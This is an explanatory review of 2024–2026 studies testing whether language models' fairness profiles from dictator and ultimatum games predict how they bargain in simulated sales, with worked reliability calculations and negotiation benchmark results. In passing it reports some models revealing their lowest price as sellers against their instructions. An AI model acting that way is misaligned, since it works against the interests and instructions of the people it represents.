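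Changing the wording of a question can change its meaning. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models rated ways of allocating resources, and they approved of fewer when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable". The change affected advanced reasoning models less. People also approve of fewer allocations when the question says "fair", which is reasonable because an allocation can be acceptable without being fair.

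Liu and colleagues found an effect that is harder to excuse. In their main experiment, participants rated their emotions before deciding whether to punish. When the researchers dropped the rating but kept the split, the price of punishing and the rules the same, punishment fell, and it fell further for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than for people.

### Coherent choices, unsteady preferences

In some tasks, models choose remarkably coherently despite this sensitivity to wording. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and risk, and the models answered with a single letter. All twelve got a perfect score on pairs where one portfolio was plainly better. They also rarely chose in circles, such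 as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On an index where 1 means no circles, the lowest score was 0.857 and four models scored 1.

Features that should have been irrelevant affected the models' preferences. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position on the list, and nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating both positions alike. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original pair. On a second index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. These changes mostly left the models' order of preference intact but altered its strength, which affects the choice only when two options are about equally attractive.

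In a dictator game, keeping everything and giving half can easily be about equally attractive. In Fehr and Schmidt's simple model, a dictator with $10 to divide and Gemma's beta of 0.542 would value keeping everything at 4.58 and giving half at 5. The difference is so small that an irrelevant word could change the choice from one to the other. Preferences about fairness are probably less stable than the attitudes to risk that Buchanan and Foster measured, since lotteries were easily the most stable of Dong and colleagues' tasks.

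Reasoning seems to make models more coherent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering obey the axioms of rational choice more consistently. But these models were still easy to sway through the prompt. The small Qwen3 model that the team studied most closely refused every gamble after a prompt that induced mild fear.

The answers a researcher allows can matter as much as the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values 24 models endorse with the choices they make. To measure stated preferences, they had each model compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. To measure revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas where the values conflict. Each procedure ranks the values, and the correlation between the two rankings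 shows how far a model's choices match what it endorses.

When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one of two answers in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two value rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the researchers discarded those neutral answers and used only firm ones for the ranking. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below, because too few firm choices remained to support a ranking. The format also affected which models looked consistent. Across 16 models, the more capable ones matched their stated values better when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58), but not in the other two formats (−0.2 and −0.04).

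Moral dilemmas differ greatly from bicycle sales, but the standard fairness games also force a choice. A model that would answer "it depends who the other person is", if it could, has to give a figure, and half is the obvious one, so the answer looks the same whether the preference behind it is firm or barely exists. Someone comparing game profiles with sales records could run into the same problem as Mahajan and colleagues, and find a strong relationship or none depending on whether the agents were free to decline a deal.

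### How unreliability limits a forecast

Even if models have lasting dispositions that govern how they sell, unreliable measurement would hide part of the relationship. If each measured score is a true value plus an error unrelated to anything else, the errors don't change the covariance between game scores and sales results, but they increase the spread of both. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it shrinks. As with people, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

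If the true correlation between game scores and sales results is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44. The measured scores would share only 19 percent of their variation, compared with 64 percent for the true values. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.55. A researcher would need about twenty models for a correlation of 0.44 to reach statistical significance, and even with that many would miss the relationship about half the time.

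How to deal with measurement error depends on its source. Random variation between runs is easy to handle because it averages out, and some models show little of it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a model's average ultimatum offer over 50 games typically varied by a point or two from one run to the next, and by 5 points at most. The differences between models were much larger, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Those figures imply a reliability of about 0.97 for a single run.

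That 0.97 applies to one wording of the game, and repeating a prompt doesn't remove a model's reaction to the prompt itself. If a new wording raised every model's gift by ten points, forecasts of the level would suffer but the ranking of the models would stay the same. The ranking can change only if a wording affects models unevenly. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate, listing the two options in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and 40 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Effects like this were uncommon across the benchmark's repeated games, where only 8 of 71 tests of purely cosmetic changes gave a significant result, compared with 56 of 111 tests of changes that added or altered content. The ultimatum game had too few runs to test in the same way.

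To distinguish the two kinds of error, suppose the variance between models in lasting generosity is 4, the variance from differences in how they react to wording is also 4, and the random variance of a single answer is 8.

| How researchers measure each model | Wording variance left | Random variance left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer to 1 wording | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 100 answers to 1 wording | 4 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
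| 10 answers to each of 10 wordings | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The last two rows use the same number of answers. If a researcher collected 100 answers to one wording and then another 100 to the same wording, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.99. The profile is therefore an extremely reliable record of how the models answer that prompt, but its reliability as a measure of their generosity in general can't rise above 0.5, however many answers to that wording the researcher collects.

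The wording of the sales instructions may also affect the results. If models vary as much in how they react to that wording as they do to the wording of the game, sales results from one set of instructions have a reliability of only 0.5 as a measure of lasting generosity, no matter how many bicycles the agents sell. A game profile averaged over ten wordings would then correlate with the sales results at only √(0.89 × 0.5), or about 0.67, even if the same generosity governed both tasks. Averaging the sales over many sets of instructions would raise that correlation, but an owner selling a bicycle will use one set and wants to know what the agent will do under it.

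## Transfer experiments: the same model measured in one task and tested in another

A game profile, even a reliably measured one, may describe only how a model divides money with a silent recipient. To find out whether it predicts behavior elsewhere, researchers have to measure the model in one task and check the forecast in another. The studies that come closest to this mostly use other games or writing tasks as the second task. One study includes simulated sales, but it compares how the same change affects each task and doesn't forecast prices from a profile.

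### Short tests and longer games

The fullest comparison is in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). The researchers gave fifteen short tests to three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Ten of the tests came from economics and psychology, and the researchers designed the other five. Each run involves 220 choices. In 165 of them, the model plays a dictator game, dividing tokens between itself and a recipient who has no say, and the cost of giving varies. Most of the rest ask what the model would give up for an environmental cause, such as retiring carbon permits. There is no ultimatum game, so the experiment bears only on dictator results.

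The same models then played three games with a scripted partner, for one to five rounds. In each round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public-goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token returns less than a token to the contributor, but usually more than a token to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
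- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is how hard a player works a shared stock, which can run down and collapse.

The prompt gave the partner's full rule, such as copying the model's last move. The researchers built 500 scenarios for each game, varying the returns, starting wealth and number of rounds. Choices also changed an environmental score that didn't count towards anyone's earnings.

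To put the tests and the games on one scale, the researchers described both with a single formula:

U = (1/10) × { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE }.

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the other player's earnings, and E is the environmental score. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the other player. When a is 0, the model values only its own earnings, and when a is 0.5, it values both players' earnings equally. If q is 0 and the environment isn't at stake, the formula is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with beta = a and alpha = −a.

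Mistakes can look like generosity in data of this kind. A completely selfish player who picked numbers at random would contribute 5 tokens on average. The researchers therefore estimated the weights jointly with five features of how a model decides: how closely it follows the values the formula assigns, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. For the first feature, they assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to

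exp(precision × value of the action).

Suppose a selfish player has two options, and one pays it a token more, a difference of 0.1 on the formula's scale. The player picks the better option 88 percent of the time with a precision of 20, but only 62 percent of the time with a precision of 5. Someone who ignored errors might mistake the other 38 percent of choices for kindness.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, their preferences differed greatly between the two settings. In the short tests, all three weighted their own and the recipient's payoff about equally, so a was about 0.5. In all three games, a was close to zero. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings, which is a problem for profiles built on inequity aversion. In the short tests, the models' choices seemed to depend on the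 size of the total and hardly at all on whether the shares were equal.

Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the contributor loses 0.4 overall. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, a model should contribute in the last round if 0.8a is more than 0.4(1 − a), which is true when a is above one third. A model with an a of 0.5 should therefore contribute all 10 tokens, and a model with an a of 0 should contribute none.

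The two values also give different forecasts for the bicycle. With the short tests' a of 0.5, the seller's agent values a sale at price p at half of (p − 60) plus half of (100 − p), before the formula's scaling. This comes to 20 at every price, so the agent has no reason to prefer 99 to 61, and the short tests don't predict a price. With the games' a of 0, the agent is a hard bargainer and holds out for 100.

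Some of the apparent selfishness might have come from poor planning, since contributing in an early round can increase later earnings. To check this, the researchers used the preferences fitted to the short tests to predict what each model would do in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they kept a lot and left their partners with little, although the short tests implied a fairly even outcome. Predictions of the partner's earnings failed less consistently. A selfish model can leave its partner well off, because avoiding a joint loss or preserving the shared stock benefits both players.

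The short tests therefore mispredicted the level of behaviour in the games. They also couldn't have helped much in ranking the models by altruism, because all three were near 0.5 in the tests and near 0 in the games.

The result is more surprising because every scenario described the choice as a contribution to a community or as work on a community resource, and such labels tend to make people more cooperative. If a norm of sharing made the models generous in the short tests, the word "community" wasn't enough to evoke it in the games. Perhaps models calculate when they are given several rounds of rules and payoff formulas, but think about fairness when they are given a menu of possible splits. The researchers used only one description of each game, so they couldn't test this.

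### What an instruction carries from one task to another

The models were much more consistent between the short tests and the games when they had instructions. Without instructions, the two had differed by about half the scale. The instructions were 24 personas, each a short paragraph telling the model what to care about, such as "your own material outcome" alone or other people's outcomes alone. For personas that called for an a of 0, the average estimate was 0.009 in the short tests and 0.052 in the games. For those that called for an a of 1, it was 0.958 and 0.929. This favours the role account, which holds that a model's conduct depends mainly on its role and instructions.

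The models followed finer instructions less well. In the games, personas that gave money a weight of one third or one half produced nearly the same average estimates, 0.471 and 0.484. A persona that cared only about the environment produced an environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. The models' ranking also changed between settings. Of all the models, Gemma had estimated preferences that matched its instructions best in the games, with a correlation of 0.92, but worst in the short tests, with 0.79, so an owner who used the short tests to choose the most obedient model would have passed over Gemma.

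The researchers also tested the fitted models on unseen choices. For each game, they estimated each language model's preferences and errors from three quarters of the scenarios and predicted its choices in the rest. They compared this with versions that assumed each language model's preferences matched its persona exactly and estimated only its errors. The full version predicted significantly better in every game, on every accuracy measure they used, although the paper shows the size of the gains only in plots. So even when a language model has instructions, its choices in some scenarios of a game help predict its choices in others, beyond what can be predicted from the instructions alone.

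The researchers then applied what they had fitted in one game to another without adjustment, and compared the results with a perfect planner that had the preferences stated in the persona. The transferred versions generally predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the planner did. They did modestly worse than the planner for Qwen when forecasting the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool dilemma to the public-goods game. The collective-risk dilemma was the best game to forecast from for all three models and on every measure. The researchers suggest that this is because contributing is costly in it, as in the public-goods game, and crossing a threshold can prevent a disaster, as in the common-pool dilemma.

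This is real evidence of transfer, but it has limits. The perfect planner is easy to beat on some measures because it gives almost no probability to choices it considers mistakes, and real models often make such choices. The scores also average over 23 personas. A model told to look after only itself will probably be selfish in two different games, so a fit to one game will predict its behavior in the other. In that case, the instruction may be most of what carries over, and anyone with access to the prompt already knows it. The three games also share a format, with 10 tokens per round, numbers from 0 to 10 and a scripted partner.

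The results without instructions are better evidence of the models' native dispositions. Altruism was near zero in all three games, so someone who had seen one game could forecast the level in another. We would also see this if the models tried to maximise their own score whenever a task looked like a game with a score.

A sale is in some ways closer to the games than to the short tests, because the counterpart reacts and the exchange often takes several rounds. If that resemblance matters, dictator results will make models look more generous than they are when they sell. A sale also involves hidden values and a buyer who can plead, which neither the tests nor the games included.

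### One lever that moves several games

Researchers can also connect two tasks by changing something inside a model and watching how it behaves in both. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does this with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used two dictator prompts that differed in a single word. The model gave 49.1 percent on average as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent as a "selfish" one. They compared its internal activity under the two prompts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into many separate features that are easier to interpret. From the features that differed in the same direction under nine versions of the prompt pair, they kept the 2,048 strongest and used about a third of those to build the steering vector mentioned above.

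There is good evidence that these features affect how much the model gives. In one test, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with their values under the selfish prompt. The average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points when they did this to features that are more active in multi-step reasoning, by 1.0 point for features that are more active in quick judgements, and by 0.6 points for a random sample of the remaining features. Some of the features make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others do the same for "zero" and "minimal". Steering made almost no difference to the model's answers to three number puzzles, so the vector doesn't simply push every number up.

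The vector came only from the dictator game, but it also shifted behaviour in the ultimatum, public-goods and trust games. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers as a proposer and the lowest offer it would accept as a responder. The vector therefore seems to strengthen something more like a rule of equal sharing than kindness. If the same happened in a sale, a steered seller might ask for less but turn down more low bids.

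None of this shows that an unsteered profile predicts anything. Suppose a model's behaviour in game k is

b + c × s,

where s is the strength of the steering, b is what the model does without steering, and c is how strongly it responds. Both b and c can differ from game to game. The experiment shows that c has the same sign in several games. To forecast from a profile, we need to know whether models with a high b in one game also have a high b in another, which is a different question. Alcohol slows down both typing and walking, but it doesn't follow that fast typists are fast walkers.

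The unsteered figures for this model also don't match well. It gave away 46.4 percent in the dictator game but invested only 16.4 percent in the trust game, even though only the trust game offered a possible return. A forecast of investment based on the dictator result would have been almost three times the actual figure. Because the experiment included only one model, it could not test whether dictator results predict how models rank on investment.

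Based on the experiment, if a developer changes a model in a way that strengthens this internal direction, a rise in dictator giving is a reasonable sign that the model's behavior in other sharing games will shift the same way. The experiment didn't include a sale, so the effect on prices is unknown.

### Preferences that don't make a model try harder

A model that sells something has to choose between outcomes, describe the goods and argue for its price, and it could do the describing and arguing well or badly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work to get outcomes they prefer.

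Zhou and Ackerman had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. From these choices they fitted each model's ranking of the outcomes. These rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent. The rankings are an excellent measure of how a model answers this kind of question.

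The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the preferences had no effect, entries written for a preferred outcome would win half the time.

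They won 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent) across 8,400 pairs of entries before ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking made no difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help.

The judges could detect differences in quality, and the models could write better entries when the prompt encouraged them to. Adding a plea to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time and improved results in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its entry won 61.2 percent of comparisons. Entries that would fund something harmful won 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated cause.

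These preferences concern strangers' lives and public policy, not dividing money, so the result is only indirect evidence about fairness profiles. Still, it is a clear case of a measurement that predicts more answers of the same kind almost perfectly but does not predict behaviour in a different task at all. It also fits the persona results, since the models' work changed with an explicit instruction but not with a measured preference. A seller's agent with a generous profile may argue for a high price just as well as a selfish one if its owner tells it to.

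Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026) with more mixed results. Models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Perhaps preferences carry over to decisions better than to effort. Accepting or refusing a buyer's offer is a decision, so a fairness profile might better predict which bids an agent accepts than how hard it argues for more.

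### From ultimatum offers to sale prices

A profile that gets the price wrong might still predict how a sale responds to a change in conditions. One way to check is to make the same change in an ultimatum game and in a sale, with the same models. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Language of Bargaining* by changing the language the models negotiated in.

They used NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built for games between two models (*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, 2024). Unlike in the standard ultimatum game, players in its version can exchange several counteroffers over the 100 units. In the sale game, only the seller knows the production cost and only the buyer knows what the object is worth to the buyer. In the resource exchange game, each player starts with a lot of one resource and little of another, and the two can trade.

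Sinha and colleagues ran 4,320 games in which four models, all now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku), played each other in every pairing. The models negotiated in English in some games. In the rest, they had an added instruction to speak and bargain only in Gujarati, Hindi or Punjabi.

| Language | First ultimatum offer, out of 100 | Ultimatum acceptance rate | Seller's gain, out of a surplus of 20 | Sale acceptance rate | Units traded in resource exchange |
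|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% | 7.1 | 97.1% | 16.1 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% | 7.9 | 98.8% | 18.8 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% | 8.2 | 100% | 18.7 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% | 8.2 | 99.4% | 18.6 |

Using Punjabi lowered first offers in the ultimatum game by more than 5 units. Punjabi still produced the lowest offers when Sinha and colleagues tried three other versions of the instruction, including one written in the target language. If models that offer less in the ultimatum game also bargain harder as sellers, sellers should have gained more in Punjabi than in English. They gained slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

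Sellers gained 1.05 more in Punjabi than in English, which is close to the drop in ultimatum offers of 5.35 units out of 100, or 1.07 out of a surplus of 20. But individual sales varied so much that this estimate has a margin of error of roughly 1.8 in either direction, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one more than twice as large. Sellers also gained 1.1 more in Hindi, where ultimatum offers were a little higher than in English, and 0.8 more in Gujarati, where offers were practically the same. If sellers really did do better in these languages, the improvement had little to do with ultimatum offers.

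The first offer didn't even predict the final split of the 100 units well. Proposers ended up with an average of 63.3 in Punjabi and 62.1 in English, again with no significant difference. Counteroffers let a responder raise a low opening offer, just as they let a buyer bring down a high asking price.

Other effects of the language also depended on the game. Acceptance rates in the ultimatum game fell in all three Indian languages, significantly in Gujarati and Punjabi, while in the sale they rose slightly from an already very high level. In resource exchange, the models traded more in every other language than in English, but each player still finished with about 30 units on average. Someone who had seen only the ultimatum results would have expected more negotiations in Gujarati to fail, but there was no sign of this in the sales.

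The effects of instructions about tactics have transferred better than those of a change of language. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4, as the second player, either to fake desperation and beg or to be cunning and insult its opponent. Both instructions raised its win rate in all three games, so a test in the ultimatum game would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the sale. But a higher win rate doesn't always mean more money. In the ultimatum game, the cunning player won 82 percent of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about 49 because more of its games ended without a deal.

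Bianchi and colleagues also compared four models without special instructions, and a model's rank in the ultimatum game did not predict its rank as a seller. Claude 2.1 earned the most as the first player in the ultimatum game, but all four models got similar prices in the sale, where the seller moves first. In about a fifth of its sales, GPT-3.5 seemed to mistake its production cost of 40 for its target price. This mistake can leave the whole surplus to the buyer, and it would be hard to predict from how the model splits $100.

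## Bargaining experiments: how models divide the gains in simulated sales

Researchers who simulate a sale set both reservation prices, so they can calculate how an agreed price divides the surplus. If models bargained the way most of them play the dictator game, each side would get about half. Some averages are near half, but even an equal split may have nothing to do with fairness. The same model often keeps far more as a seller than as a buyer, and its share also changes with the opponent, the opening price and the model's training.

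### The same model as buyer and seller

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. For 400 of the products, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. Neither agent knew the other's reservation price. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. The instructions included bargaining advice, such as opening with an aggressive price.

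| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

A forecast that o3 would get half the gains would have been nearly right when it was the buyer and wrong by 27 percentage points when it was the seller. When o3 negotiated with itself, the seller got 67.7 percent of the gains. Both sides had the same preferences, so the difference must come from their roles, and the seller has the advantage of naming a price first. DeepSeek-V3 ranked third among buyers but last among sellers, so no single ranking of models by generosity could have predicted both results.

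DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost equally when it negotiated with itself, with 48.5 percent going to the buyer and 51.5 percent to the seller. When it sold to o3, it kept only 38.2 percent. It didn't hold out for an equal split against a tougher opponent, so its sales to itself are not enough to call it fair-minded.

The most lopsided pairing was Gemini 2.5 Flash buying from o3, where the buyer got 11.6 percent of the gains on average. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a buyer who knowingly accepted that share would have an alpha of at most 0.15. But Flash wasn't given the seller's cost, so it may not have been able to tell how small its share was.

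Concessions are a poor sign of generosity too. As a seller, o3 gave up a larger fraction of its remaining margin per round than any other model, yet kept the most. It had more room to concede because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Flash conceded fastest among the buyers and got the least. It also closed the fewest deals, 86.4 percent compared with 98 percent for o3, so its concessions didn't secure more agreements either. These patterns come from only five models, so they don't prove that the tactics caused the results.

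The size of the surplus can also change how models divide it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports supply-chain negotiations with three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2. Raising the retail price from 60 to 120 tripled the margin from 30 to 90 and increased the buyer's share from 39.9 to 52.7 percent. A forecast of an equal split is fairly close in both cases, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no change in the shares, because tripling every payoff triples every utility and leaves the preferred division the same.

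### Total surplus and how equally it is divided

A sale often involves more than a price. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a benchmark called AgenticPay, with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Forty of the tasks have one buyer and one seller, and the rest add more traders. The agents have to agree on a whole contract, including terms such as delivery speed, the length of a lease or a return policy. Each side has its own hidden values for these terms:

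buyer's gain = value of the product − price + value of the terms to the buyer

seller's gain = price − cost + value of the terms to the seller.

If we add the buyer's and seller's gains, the price cancels out because it only moves money from one to the other. The other terms can make the total larger or smaller. The benchmark therefore needs one measure of how much of the possible surplus the agents obtain and another of how equally they divide it.

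If the bicycle's owner can deliver it at a cost of 5, and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer, the largest possible surplus rises from 40 to 50.

| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total, out of 50 | Smaller share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery, price 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Delivery, price 100 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 30% |
| Delivery, price 90 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

All five models that Liu, Gu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached agreement easily. Between 0.6 and 8.2 percent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But the agreed contracts achieved only 57 to 67 percent of the possible surplus on average, and at most 8.9 percent of any model's contracts were both efficient and fair by the benchmark's standard.

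To meet that standard, a contract must come within 5 percentage points of the largest possible surplus, and the product of the two gains, each expressed as a fraction of that surplus, must be at least 0.20. A contract that achieves the full surplus therefore qualifies even if the split is as uneven as about 72 to 28.

The product also falls when the total is small, so it doesn't separate fairness from efficiency, which it is supposed to do. In the bicycle example, the equal deal without delivery scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and fails. The 30–70 deal with delivery scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and passes as fair and efficient.

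The benchmark also reports the average total gain and the average gain of whichever side did worse. Dividing the worse-off side's gain by the total gives a cleaner measure of equality. The worse-off side got between 24 and 29 percent of the total, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the figure was 27 percent across all tasks and 30 percent in the two-party ones.

Averages by role don't show this inequality, because deals that favour the buyer cancel out deals that favour the seller. GPT-5.4's average score was 34.9 as a buyer and 32.8 as a seller, which looks balanced. A researcher who compared only those averages with a dictator gift of half would see a match, even though most individual contracts were unequal.

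The two failings also don't always occur together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest surplus in 21.2 percent of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in only 14.5 percent, yet nearly the same proportion of their agreements met both standards (8.5 and 8.1 percent). A dictator game can't predict the first failing, because the total to be divided is fixed. The agents can't reliably aim for an equal split when the other side's values are hidden. The prompts may also have affected the results, since the seller was instructed to maximise profit "while being reasonable".

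### How people bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models bargain like people. The researchers had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing a trade, which the other two could accept or reject. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the others' values after each decision and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

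In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent across the versions.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and most of their proposals would have earned them money. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, and more of its proposals would have lost it money. Other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of them.

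Qian and colleagues describe the human proposals as consistent with fairness norms, but trading equal numbers of chips doesn't mean gaining equally. For example, a player who values blue chips at $0.40 might offer three of them for three green chips, which are worth $0.50 each to both players. If the other player values blue chips at $0.90, the proposer gains $0.30 and the other player gains $1.20. Players couldn't see each other's values, so they could check only whether the numbers of chips were equal. Similarly, buyers and sellers can split the difference between their two latest offers without knowing each other's values, but the resulting price depends on their opening offers.

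GPT-4o had access to its own valuations, so hidden information doesn't explain why it proposed trades at a loss. Those proposals may reflect generosity, an attempt to get offers accepted, or miscalculation. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish the effects of social norms from those of reasoning limits and training biases. They also never mixed people and models in one group, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o would have lost to human traders. They used the May 2024 version of the model.

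*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), another comparison with people, found that the models didn't reach similar prices in a house sale. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human results came from an earlier dataset, and each of four small OpenAI models negotiated with itself 100 times.

People settled at a median of $230,000, which split the gain equally. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano were $226,300 and $228,500. Human buyers made their main concessions in about a third of the negotiation, while GPT-4.1 mini conceded at a nearly steady pace throughout. As sellers, three of the models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

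The human result may reflect agreement on the house's market value rather than a concern for fairness. Both sides saw three recent sales of nearby houses, which work out to about $124.60 per square foot. At that rate, this 1,846-square-foot house is worth almost exactly $230,000, which is also the price that splits the gains equally.

The instructions may also explain the models' low prices. The paper prints buyer prompts only for a second set of scenarios, and those prompts give the buyer a target of $225,000. If the main prompts did too, a buyer that opened at $225,000 was following its instructions.

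In that second set, Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternatives but held both reservation prices fixed. The models mostly failed to use their advantages. When the prompt included details about the house, o4-mini's median sale price was $226,300 with the seller in a strong position and $235,000 with the seller in a weak one. When both sides were weak, GPT-4.1 mini settled at $233,800 with the details and $225,000 without them. Agents that knew both reservation prices and wanted equal gains would have settled at $230,000 every time.

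### Unequal opponents

An owner who sells through an agent doesn't choose which model the buyer uses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much the buyer's model matters by having nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, negotiate simulated sales of real cars, homes and electronic devices. They gave both agents the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the budget.

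When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6.1 percent off the retail price. DeepSeek-R1 got 17.4 percent off when it bought from GPT-3.5, and gave 3 percent off when it sold to GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 earned 14 percent less as a seller than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself. That figure is the fall in price, and since the cost stayed the same, profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

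The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the choice of buyer changed the discount by no more than 2.6 percentage points, whereas the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Forecasting how one agent will trade therefore requires knowing its role and the model it trades with.

Larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better prices as both buyer and seller. Weaker inequity aversion could explain this, but greater skill is a simpler explanation, and the smaller models' mistakes support it. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 percent of cases and sold below the seller's cost in 7.9 percent. Inequity aversion can't explain a sale below cost, because the seller's payoff is already negative and the penalties in Fehr and Schmidt's formula can only lower it, so refusing is always better. Stronger models also sell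 below cost. When no deal could benefit both sides in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 percent of the time.

Other results could reflect either fairness or weak bargaining. As the buyer's budget rose, the average discount in Zhu and colleagues' experiment shrank by nearly 9 percentage points, although the prompt asked for the lowest possible price. A buyer agent might stop bargaining once the price is within its budget. But an agent that divides the gains fairly and treats the budget as the product's value would also pay more. If it estimates the seller's cost at 60, an equal split gives a price of 70 with a budget of 80 and 90 with a budget of 120.

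Opening prices cause a similar problem. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), older models negotiated over a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when the buyer made the first offer. The opening price may have pulled the model's offers towards it, or the model may have taken a high opening price as a sign that the camera cost the seller more. In the second case, a buyer who wanted equal gains would also pay more.

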